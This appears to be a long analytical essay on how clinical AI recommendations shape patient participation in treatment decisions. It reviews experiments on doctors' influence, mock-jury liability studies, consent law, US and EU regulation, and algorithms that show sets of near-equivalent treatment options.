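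*The views of women and their physicians on decision-making*, a study of treatment for urinary incontinence, found that the more strongly physicians preferred a treatment, the more they tried to steer patients towards it. Physicians asked patients which treatment they preferred but hardly ever asked why. If an AI ranking makes a urologist more confident in surgery, he might push it harder, though this is an inference that the study did not test.

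A randomised trial, *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, tested two ways of talking about a preference-sensitive decision. When the clinician stated a favourite treatment, patients moved towards it. When the clinician said explicitly that there was a choice and that the patient's views mattered, which takes almost no effort, patients felt they had slightly more room to take part.

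### The pull of a doctor's recommendation

Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers written scenarios in which one treatment was obviously best for the patient's health. The physician recommended that treatment, recommended against it or gave no advice. The recommendations significantly influenced what the volunteers chose. Following bad advice in these scenarios was much like a commission error, except that the advice came from a doctor and the patient followed it.

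Preference-sensitive decisions need a different design. In 2012, Mendel and colleagues asked 203 inpatients to choose between two drugs in a hypothetical scenario. After each patient stated a preference, they received made-up advice from a clinician to take the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched. Patients who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't, which makes it less likely that the advice had simply helped them see what they wanted.

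Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians’ recommendations are given early or late*, tested whether asking patients for their preference before giving any advice protects them. The 208 participants, all inpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, chose between two fictitious drugs that worked equally well but had different side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. One group received no advice. A second group read that their physician recommended drug A while they were reading about the drugs. The third group chose a drug, then read the same recommendation and chose again.

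Without advice, 42% of patients chose drug A, compared with 51% of those who received early advice and 71% of those who received late advice. In the late group, 47 patients had first chosen drug B, but stating that preference did not stop 27 of them from switching after the advice.

Hamann and colleagues had expected the opposite and could only speculate about why. Advice may carry more authority when it comes after patients have chosen, or people may give most weight to whatever they heard last. The difference between early advice and no advice could easily be due to chance. The patients also read the advice on paper and could not ask their doctor to explain it. Still, the result suggests a risk in the prostate case. The urologist could ask the man what he most wants to keep or avoid, listen to his answer, and then undo the benefit of that conversation by adding that he and the software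 both recommend surgery.

Peter Ubel, a co-author of the 2002 experiment, has also presented figures on real patients with prostate cancer, which the medical news outlet MDedge reported. Of 119 patients with no stated preference before seeing the doctor, 46% went on to have treatment. Of 118 who had wanted only active surveillance, 54% got it. If the other 46% had treatment, wanting surveillance made no difference to how often patients were treated. Ubel said that physicians' recommendations, by contrast, had a strong influence.

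Some of these men may have had good reasons to change their initial preference, such as something important the doctor told them about their cancer. But a study by Scherr and colleagues, summarised in *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, suggests that this is not the whole explanation. It found that recommendations to men with prostate cancer depended mainly on age and biopsy findings, not on the men's attitudes. Software that ranks treatments from the same data could make the doctor more certain of a recommendation that already leaves out what the patient wants.

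Doctors may not apply their own values when they recommend a treatment. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, surveyed US primary care physicians about choices between two treatments. In a scenario about avian flu, 63% chose the option with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 49% recommended it to a patient. Doctors seem to give survival more weight when recommending a treatment than when choosing one for themselves, and many of the ranking systems described earlier also prioritize survival.

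A doctor's recommendation can still support participation if it takes account of what the patient has said. Most of the blood cancer patients interviewed for *Treatment decision making (TDM)* wanted to discuss the benefits and risks and then have the clinician recommend a treatment. One felt "very involved" without wanting to make the final decision.

Software that influences doctors could, through them, influence patients' choices. Suppose a system led urologists to recommend surgery to 20 more of every 100 men who would have preferred surveillance. If those 20 men followed the recommendation against their own preference at the rates Mendel and colleagues found, between 5 and 10 of them would have an operation because of the software. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from hypothetical choices between drugs, and people may well be less willing to accept surgery they don't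 want.

### Simulated consultations with AI

The Shared CAIRE project in the UK came closer to observing the whole path. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, describe how 21 clinicians each worked through three simulated cases, in most of which they saw an actor playing the patient. Diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start insulin, and obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean section. The AI tool was a mock-up whose output the researchers had written in advance. They compared six arrangements:

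1. The clinician had no AI.
2. The tool gave a recommendation.
3. The tool showed relevant information but made no recommendation.
4. The tool gave both information and a recommendation.
5. A chatbot agreed a decision with the patient, and the clinician approved it or arranged a consultation.
6. A chatbot talked to the patient first, and the clinician then saw the patient with the transcript and a recommendation to hand.

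In some scenarios the recommendation matched clinical guidance, while in others it conflicted with the guidance or offered only one of several possible treatments.

The clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation, and some of their reasons concerned the patient. An obstetric doctor complained that the recommendation did not reflect the woman's mental health or her traumatic previous delivery. A diabetes doctor had a patient who wanted to know whether there were other options, but the tool showed only its recommendation. The same doctor liked having risk figures on the screen because they were hard to remember and could be shown to the patient.

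Involving the patient earlier could cause a different problem. One diabetes doctor disagreed when a chatbot recommended insulin, and said the consultation would have been harder if the patient had known about the recommendation beforehand, because it felt as though the decision had already been made. A chatbot could therefore give patients more information but leave them less to discuss with their doctor.

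According to the actors playing patients, clinicians did not mention AI in 41 of 53 consultations. That total appears to include consultations without any AI, so the rate must have been lower in those that used it. Most of the actors did not mind, but a few wondered what else they had not been told. Whatever the law requires about disclosure, a patient who doesn't know about the software can't ask whether its recommendation reflected what matters to them.

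Lawton and colleagues also asked 27 other clinicians to review transcripts of the consultations. Of these reviewers, 73% agreed with the outcome, and they rated only 10% of consultations as below expectations. They were judging clinical quality rather than patient participation. The project also couldn't show which arrangement involved patients most, because it had only about ten consultations per arrangement and mixed different scenarios. But the researchers recorded the consultations on video, so observers could still score them with OPTION.

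### When patients know that AI was involved

Patients might resist advice more readily if they know part of it came from software. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, by Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, reports two vignette experiments in Germany. In the first, 489 people imagined four visits to an eye doctor and rated their reactions from 1 to 7. The doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis.

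| AI support | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Highlighted features | 5.37 | 5.62 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | 5.00 | 5.42 |

Participants reported significantly less trust when the AI suggested a diagnosis, and they were more inclined to think that the doctor would overlook their individual circumstances. But their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. People may trust a decision less and still follow it, which would do little to increase their participation.

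The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor consulted the AI. The AI's suggested diagnosis lowered trust if the doctor looked at it alongside the images, but not if the doctor had formed an opinion first. Many participants in the first experiment had worried that doctors would rely too much on AI, and some had proposed that doctors form their own opinion before consulting it.

The participants were about 25 years old on average, and none was a real patient in these situations. The experiments also concerned diagnosis, and a patient might react quite differently to software that recommends a treatment such as removing his prostate, since he has his own views on whether the surgery is worth it.

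These vignettes did not say whether the AI agreed with the doctor, and there is very little evidence on what happens when they disagree. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by an LLM. When an AI disagreed with the doctor, the doctor seemed lazier and participants were more uncertain. This is weak evidence about real consultations, because the doctor was software and the subject was stress management.

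If real patients react like this, doctors will have a reason to keep disagreements with the AI to themselves. Lawton and colleagues mention that a disagreement could worry patients as one reason to let clinicians decide whether to tell them about AI. But a competent doctor and a sound system may favour different treatments because both are reasonable. A patient who isn't told about the disagreement would then lose a useful sign that there is a choice to make.

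### Patients who consult a system themselves

Patients can also ask an LLM for advice without a doctor. In theory, this could make up for a consultation in which the doctor mentions only one treatment. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, tested how well people use such help. The researchers asked 1,298 members of the public to identify the likely condition and choose a course of action in medical scenarios. Participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

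| | LLMs alone | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could usually identify the condition when tested alone, so most of that knowledge was lost when people interacted with them. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted this failure.

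All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details or giving a clear answer. A high score on a medical exam would not be enough to show this, since the old ones also did well when tested alone.

The trial is weaker evidence about preference-sensitive decisions. Its participants had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it, and the researchers could mark their answers right or wrong. The man with prostate cancer already has a diagnosis. He might ask an LLM what other treatments exist or what living with leakage is like, which could be an easier task and would help him take part in the decision. The trial did not test whether people ask such questions, or whether they then raise the answers with their doctor.

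### Whether AI could widen participation

Some researchers expect AI to help patients take part in decisions about their care. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 publications, concluded that AI could save clinicians time, clarify the options and match recommendations to patients' values. It also identified risks, including poor communication and neglect of patients' preferences, but argued against treating AI as a negative force.

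Doctors discuss the benefits and risks of alternatives in fewer than one decision in ten, so there is plenty of room for improvement. The Shared CAIRE clinicians wanted risk figures that they could show to patients, and software can supply those quickly. A system that listed surveillance next to surgery, with the chance of leakage under each, would give a urologist something to discuss even if he had not planned to.

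The argument that AI will give clinicians more time to involve patients is weaker. Software that summarises the record might save five minutes, but the clinic could use them to see more patients. In the Kenyan trial, the LLM assistant did not shorten the median consultation. Extra time with the patient may also not be enough to increase involvement. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a trial in patients with severe hip or knee arthritis, consultations with the aid lasted 3.9 minutes longer. The top score for involvement was given by 35% of patients with the aid and 32% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

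The benefits are therefore plausible, but they depend heavily on what the software displays and how the clinician uses it. There are also few experiments on the question. Giorgetti and colleagues reviewed 30 conceptual papers but only 6 that reported experiments. Most of the observational studies in their review were about physicians' and patients' attitudes, which may not match their behavior in a consultation.

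### How to measure the effect on participation

The most direct test would compare consultations with and without an AI recommendation. It would measure participation with OPTION and use value concordance to assess whether patients got treatments that suited them. No published study appears to have done this for treatment recommendations on a clinician's screen.

How involved patients say they felt depends on what they are asked. In *Decision-Making in Multiple Sclerosis Consultations in Italy*, patients gave high ratings on two of three scales of perceived involvement, with medians of 75 and 73 out of 100. The median was only 25 on the third scale, which covered decision-making itself and asked whether they had given an opinion on the test or treatment. Observers gave the same consultations a mean OPTION score of 29.6. A study that used only the more general questions would not have shown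 how little these patients took part in the decision.

OPTION has a different limitation because it scores what the clinician does, not whether the patient's answers affect the choice. A urologist could score well by explaining all three treatments, checking that the man understood and asking for his views, yet still recommend whatever the software ranked first. Value concordance could reveal the problem if the man had surgery when surveillance better matched his values.

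Measured value concordance depends on when researchers ask patients about their priorities. In the experiment by Hamann and colleagues, 42 of the 69 patients in the late-advice group (61%) ended up with the drug they had first chosen. If the researchers had asked about preferences only at the end, the patients who switched might have said they preferred the drug their doctor recommended, and measured concordance could have been close to 100%.

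Asking patients only at the start also has a drawback, because they can then give only their initial preferences. Researchers could avoid this by giving patients neutral information about the options and recording their priorities before the consultation. The clinician would then have the recommendation on screen in a randomly chosen half of the consultations. The preparation might make patients in both groups more assertive, so the study could underestimate how much a recommendation affects patients who have not been prepared in this way.

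## Liability, consent and regulation

Fear of liability may give a urologist a reason to follow software regardless of its accuracy. Suppose he thinks surveillance would suit a man with prostate cancer at least as well as surgery, but the software recommends surgery. If he advises surveillance and the cancer spreads, the patient's lawyer can show a jury the recommendation he rejected. If he advises surgery and the patient is left with urinary leakage, he can cite the recommendation in his defence. Surgery may therefore look safer for the urologist even if it isn't safer for the patient.

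This kind of deference is deliberate, unlike automation bias. The urologist has already formed his own view of the evidence, so a screen that made him think harder would not remove his reason to defer. But the two can combine, because a doctor already inclined to accept advice has less reason to question it if following it also offers legal protection.

A doctor's legal risk depends on how often a treatment causes harm and on how a court would judge the doctor if it did. In this invented example, every harmed patient sues:

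| | Doctor's own choice | Software's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed, of 100 | 10 | 12 |
| Lawsuits the doctor loses | 45% | 30% |
| Lost lawsuits per 100 patients | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The software's choice harms two more patients but leads to fewer lawsuits against the doctor. It would remain legally safer for the doctor until it harmed 15 patients in 100.

### What mock jurors decide about treatment advice

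In a negligence case, the court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonable or typical doctor would have. Many legal scholars expected this test to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because it favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that prediction with members of the US public.

Participants read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

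| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Agreement with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI recommended it. Participants therefore gave the AI's recommendation more weight than standard practice. Rejecting unusual advice did not protect physicians, who were rated slightly lower than those who followed it.

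The experiment has several weaknesses. Of the 2,060 people who completed it, the researchers excluded 704, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. After these exclusions, the two versions in which the physician rejected the advice had fewer participants than the others (595 against 761), so the checks may have removed different kinds of people from different versions. However, the results held when the researchers included everyone. Participants also rated the physician individually, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury, and a rating of 4.55 cannot be converted into a chance of losing a lawsuit.

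The ratings are also hard to interpret because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the advice was correct whenever physicians rejected it and bad whenever they accepted it. Participants may have judged physicians who rejected it for being wrong when the AI was right, rather than for disagreeing with the AI. In the prostate case, a lawyer could suggest that surgery would have gone better but could not prove it, and the experiment does not show how jurors would respond to that uncertainty.

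The study shows that doctors may have a legal reason to defer to the AI, but it did not measure what doctors do, so it cannot show how many act on that reason. It also had no version without AI, so it cannot show whether a hospital that introduces such a system increases its doctors' legal risk.

### When AI contradicts a radiologist

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied liability for missed diagnoses in a paper that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, including one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what jurors heard about AI and included a comparison without AI.

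| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of jurors took the patient's side when AI had found the cancer, again a higher share than when the AI had also missed it.

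In the first case, jurors sided with the patient about 17 percentage points more often when the AI had contradicted the radiologist than when there was no AI, and only about 6 points less often when it had agreed. At these rates, if the AI had found the bleed in more than roughly a quarter of the missed cases that reached court, jurors would side with patients more often overall than if the radiologists had worked without it. This calculation leaves out lawsuits avoided because the AI helped a radiologist spot a bleed.

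Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologists. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often it wrongly clears a scan reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right until they learn otherwise. A hospital with local figures on its software's errors could therefore give its doctors some protection when they disagree with the software.

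These results transfer only partly to treatment advice. The scan did show a bleed, and the AI's finding it is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have found it too, so jurors may have been right to give this weight. An AI recommendation for surgery is much weaker evidence that surveillance was a mistake, especially if the patient wanted surveillance. But jurors may not make this distinction, and neither study tested a case in which a doctor rejected AI advice because of the patient's preferences.

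Bernstein's group also tested whether a radiologist's working routine affects mock jurors' verdicts, in a follow-up study published in *Nature Health* and covered by Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. About 75% of the jurors found fault with a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The study was small, with 282 participants, and the case again concerned diagnosis rather than treatment. Still, a routine that preserves the doctor's independent judgement may also be easier to defend in court.

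### Who should be liable

In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) describe a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. The system gives a 76% chance of condition A and recommends the treatment for it. The doctor has good reason to believe the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist, and the symptoms fit, so she follows the advice. The patient turns out to have a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous.

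Under the usual standard, a doctor who makes the wrong decision is negligent if a specialist would have made the right one. But Holm and colleagues compare overruling an AI system to overruling a senior colleague on the phone, and argue that most clinicians who rely too much on AI in such circumstances are not negligent. Even if a system's 76% estimate for condition A is accurate, 24 of every 100 similar patients will have something else, so a doctor could follow a sensible policy and still harm some of them.

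In a *JAMA Health Forum* article that Bettelheim cites, Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to the belief that the human operator controls how the technology is used.

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also holds that when a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim reports that the association wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

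The association had already published a framework dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover another's legal costs. A vendor that is nominally liable could use such a clause to pass the cost back to a hospital.

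Protecting doctors who decline AI advice would address the incentive that the mock-jury studies found, because a urologist could support surveillance without worrying that rejecting the AI's recommendation would count against him. But broad protection would also cover doctors who ignore good advice without a good reason. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers did not fully follow most of the sound advice in red alerts. A narrower law could protect doctors who record a clinical reason for declining, or record that the patient understood the options and preferred another one. The association represents physicians, and its policy is so far a request to legislators.

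Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation, in which patients receive payment for unexpected injuries without having to prove negligence. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. No-fault compensation would spare the junior doctor's patient from working out whether to sue the hospital, the developer or both, and it would give doctors less reason to follow AI advice to protect themselves legally. Critics object that such schemes cost more and weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

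No-fault compensation is less suited to complaints about consent, where the patient had no say in the decision. New Zealand's scheme excludes injuries that are an ordinary consequence of treatment. Urinary leakage is a well-known consequence of prostate surgery, so the man in the example might receive nothing for it, even if he would have chosen surveillance if anyone had told him about it.

### Consent and reasonable alternatives

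The leading British case on informed consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and a small build, so there was a risk of about 9 to 10% that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk because she thought that mentioning it would lead women to ask for a caesarean section. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left him with severe disabilities.

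The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The second part of the test matters when the software has no data on patients' preferences. If the man has told his urologist that his sex life is very important to him, the risk of erectile problems is material whatever weight the software gives it.

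In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court explained how to decide which alternatives are reasonable. Suppose ten treatments are possible, and a doctor concludes that only four are reasonable for this patient. The doctor must tell the patient about all four, not only the one the doctor prefers, but need not mention the other six if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision to rule them out.

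A urologist therefore could not omit surveillance just because the software ranked it third, since doctors widely accept it for small prostate cancers. But where doctors are divided about a treatment, a patient who never heard of it may have no claim if the software hid it or marked it down and a responsible group of doctors would also have left it out. If most doctors in a specialty came to use the same software, its cut-off points could gradually influence what the profession regards as reasonable.

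In the United States, the standard for what doctors must disclose depends on the state. Roughly half the states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would, and most of the others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Both standards generally cover alternatives as well as risks. The physician standard gives software more room to influence what patients hear, because it depends on what doctors normally say.

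A patient who sues over consent usually also has to show that proper information would have led to a different choice and avoided the harm. Many US courts ask what a reasonable person would have chosen. This test suits preference-sensitive decisions poorly, because reasonable people choose differently. A jury might decide that a reasonable man could well have had surgery, even if the patient suing would have refused it.

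Consent law can counteract the pressure to follow AI advice. A urologist who explains all three options and records why the man chose surveillance has evidence of a proper decision if the cancer later spreads. But doctors may not have that conversation even when the law requires it. American courts had required informed consent for decades by 1993, yet most of the complex decisions from that year that Braddock and colleagues studied involved no discussion of alternatives.

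### Whether doctors must disclose the use of AI

The duty to discuss alternatives applies whether or not a doctor uses AI. It is less clear whether the doctor must mention the software. One could argue that a patient would think it significant that a program had ranked surgery first, particularly if nobody had asked about the patient's preferences. One could also argue that doctors do not have to list every textbook, calculator or colleague they consult. Courts have had few opportunities to settle the question.

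Patients generally want to know when AI is involved in a decision about their care. Schaffernak and colleagues cite several studies in which patients expected physicians to disclose this and explain how the AI contributed. However, *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* notes that health systems have no agreed template for telling them.

Some US states, including Texas, have passed laws on disclosing AI use to patients. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending a course of treatment based on the patient's record. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health care service or treatment by the time the service or treatment is first provided, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

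California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply to messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed first, or to a recommendation that only the urologist sees. California has since passed further laws, which *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) describes as making hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, answerable for how AI behaves in clinical care.

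Telling patients that AI was involved does little by itself to help them take part in the decision. A man who signs a form stating that the clinic uses AI still may not know that the software recommended surgery, that its ranking was based mostly on survival, or that surveillance is an option. He would learn much more if his clinician said, "The program put surgery first, but its ranking doesn't account for how you feel about the side effects." A law that requires only notice of AI use doesn't require clinicians to give this explanation.

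### The US rules on decision support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
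3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that meets all four conditions can reach clinics without FDA review. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly. A list of treatment options could qualify, even in order of priority, but a single specific output or directive could not. The agency cited automation bias, saying that users are more likely to over-rely on one answer than on several options. It also said that over-reliance is more likely when a decision is urgent. Experiments that compare one recommendation with several test the assumption about single answers.

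Under the 2022 approach, a program that displayed only "surgery" would have counted as a device, while one that listed surgery, radiotherapy and surveillance in ranked order might not have. This gave developers a reason to show alternatives, but not to show their value weights or leave the list unranked. They could also have added two weak alternatives simply to avoid regulation.

The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense for a patient with bacterial meningitis, for whom a list of alternatives to antibiotics would be useless or even dangerous. Since three options are appropriate for the man with prostate cancer, the exception should not cover a program that recommends only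 surgery to him.

It is difficult to decide when only one option is appropriate. A developer will often decide this first, and the decision may include a value judgement. If the developer assumes that any loss of survival is unacceptable, surgery can look like the only appropriate treatment for a fit man of 66. The four conditions concern whether the clinician can check the recommendation and do not require anyone to ask the patient what he wants.

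US Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and which belong to the federal office for health information technology. The bill aims to examine higher-risk tools rigorously while widening access to lower-risk ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026. A program that recommends prostate treatments might count as low-risk because a specialist checks its output, or as high-risk because it can lead to an irreversible operation that the patient would not have chosen.

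### The European rules

The EU AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, particularly when the system recommends decisions for people to make. Software for treatment decisions will usually count as high-risk, because EU law generally treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

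A developer might try to meet the awareness requirement with a warning or a training course, but neither is likely to be enough, since most students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment followed false alerts despite a warning. Similarly, a doctor who has the right to override advice may still fear the legal consequences of doing so. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, may shift some of the burden to manufacturers. It treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence.

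The Act also contains a right to explanation. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI can ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) regards the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations. But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services, but not treatment advice in general. Programs that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices, probably including the urologist's software, fall outside the article.

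Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that a clinician usually makes the final decision, which can weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. According to official guidance that Holm and colleagues quote, the human involvement must be meaningful, and the person involved must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". A urologist who always approved the software's first choice might not meet that standard, but a patient would find this hard to prove.

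A patient with a right to an explanation may still get one that does not help him decide. A list of the data that most affected the ranking would not tell the man with prostate cancer what he would gain or lose by choosing surveillance. Ankolekar proposes that explanations should cover what the system recommends, how confident it is, its main limitations and the viable alternatives, and that clinics should then check whether patients can answer questions about these points. Patients could then use the explanation to make their decision.

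An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the duties apply, developers of treatment software do not have to comply with Article 14, though medical device law already applies to them.

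Hospitals may need the extra time. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* reports a 2026 survey of 109 clinical, managerial, legal and technical staff at one Romanian centre. About 68% were familiar with the GDPR, but only 25% with the AI Act. One centre cannot represent Europe, but a hospital whose staff do not know about the oversight rules is unlikely to give its doctors the time and authority to apply them.

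## Showing several options instead of one recommendation

The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured lists over single answers because of automation bias, but lists have other advantages. If the urologist's screen shows surgery, radiotherapy and surveillance instead of only "surgery", he can see that there is a choice to make, and he doesn't have to remember the other two treatments himself when he talks to the patient.

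An option set can also convey uncertainty. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, trained several algorithms on the same simulated patients, some of whom would do equally well on either of two treatments. The algorithms disagreed about some of these patients because each had to recommend a single treatment. With real patients, the recommended treatment could then depend on which algorithm the hospital had bought.

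For participation, the most important argument for showing several options is that it leaves room for patients' preferences. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, point out that when software scores treatments by survival, many score nearly the same even though they differ in other ways. A large dose may keep as many patients alive as a moderate one but cause worse side effects. Some patients would also choose a less invasive treatment if it worked about as well. Showing all the near-equal treatments lets clinician and patient choose between them on grounds the score leaves out.

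Lists have drawbacks too. They take longer to read and discuss, can include poor treatments, and might make a doctor hesitate. How serious these problems are depends on how the software picks the treatments and what doctors do with the list.

### Building an option set

The simplest rule keeps every treatment whose score is close enough to the best one:

keep a treatment if its score ≥ (1 − m) × best score

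Here m is the margin, such as 0.05 for 5%. The treatments in this table are invented:

| Treatment | Estimated survival | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 80–90% |
| B | 82% | 78–86% |
| C | 75% | 71–79% |
| D | 70% | 59–81% |

With a margin of 2%, the cut-off is 83.3% and the software shows only A. At 5%, the cut-off falls to 80.75% and the software also shows B. At 12% it adds C, and at 20% it shows all four.

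Like the cut-offs for Watson's colour groups, the margin is a value judgement, here about how much survival a patient may give up for something else. If the developer sets it at 5%, a patient who would accept 75% survival to avoid the side effects of A and B never sees C. The option set therefore accommodates a patient's preferences only when following them lowers survival by no more than the margin.

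Tang and colleagues chose a proportional margin over a fixed number of points because a loss that a fairly healthy patient could tolerate might be devastating for a very sick one. The margin's effect depends on the scoring, which in their sepsis system was +100 for survival and −100 for death. If a patient's chance of survival is p, the expected score is about 200p − 100, ignoring a small discount for later outcomes. A 5% margin then allows the chance of survival to fall by 0.05 × (p − 0.5), which is two percentage points for a patient with a 90% chance, half a percentage point for one with a 60% chance, and nothing for one with an even chance. Below even odds, the score is negative and the rule no longer works, so the algorithm learned from the single best action instead.

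Small losses can compound when treatment lasts several days. If a doctor chose an option 5% below the best at each of five decisions in a row, the final result could be 23% below the best. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues made the algorithm assume that the doctor will pick the worst treatment in every later set. A treatment stays in the set only if its expected result is within the margin under that assumption. They proved that this works when patients can never return to an earlier state, a condition that real patients don't always meet.

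The researchers applied the method to the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. At a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable combination. Many sets of acceptable combinations contained neighbouring doses. For patients whose records were not used to train the algorithm, the estimated value of choosing from the sets was 3% or 8% lower than that of always taking the best action, depending on the estimation method.

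Healthier patients had larger sets. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. That is plausible, but the scoring gives healthier patients a wider margin, which may explain some of the pattern. The system also sometimes rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The researchers think these patients may have been so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. If so, patients or their families would want to know about this choice. But doctors seldom give the highest doses except to the sickest patients, so the rating could also be an error caused by too few comparable records.

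Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues instead build sets from the uncertainty of the estimates. One of their methods finds the treatment with the highest lower limit, then keeps every treatment whose upper limit reaches that value. In the table above, A has the highest lower limit, 80%. The software would keep A, B and D, because D's range extends to 81%. It would drop C, even though C's estimated survival is higher than D's. D stays on the list because few patients have received it and its true effect is unclear.

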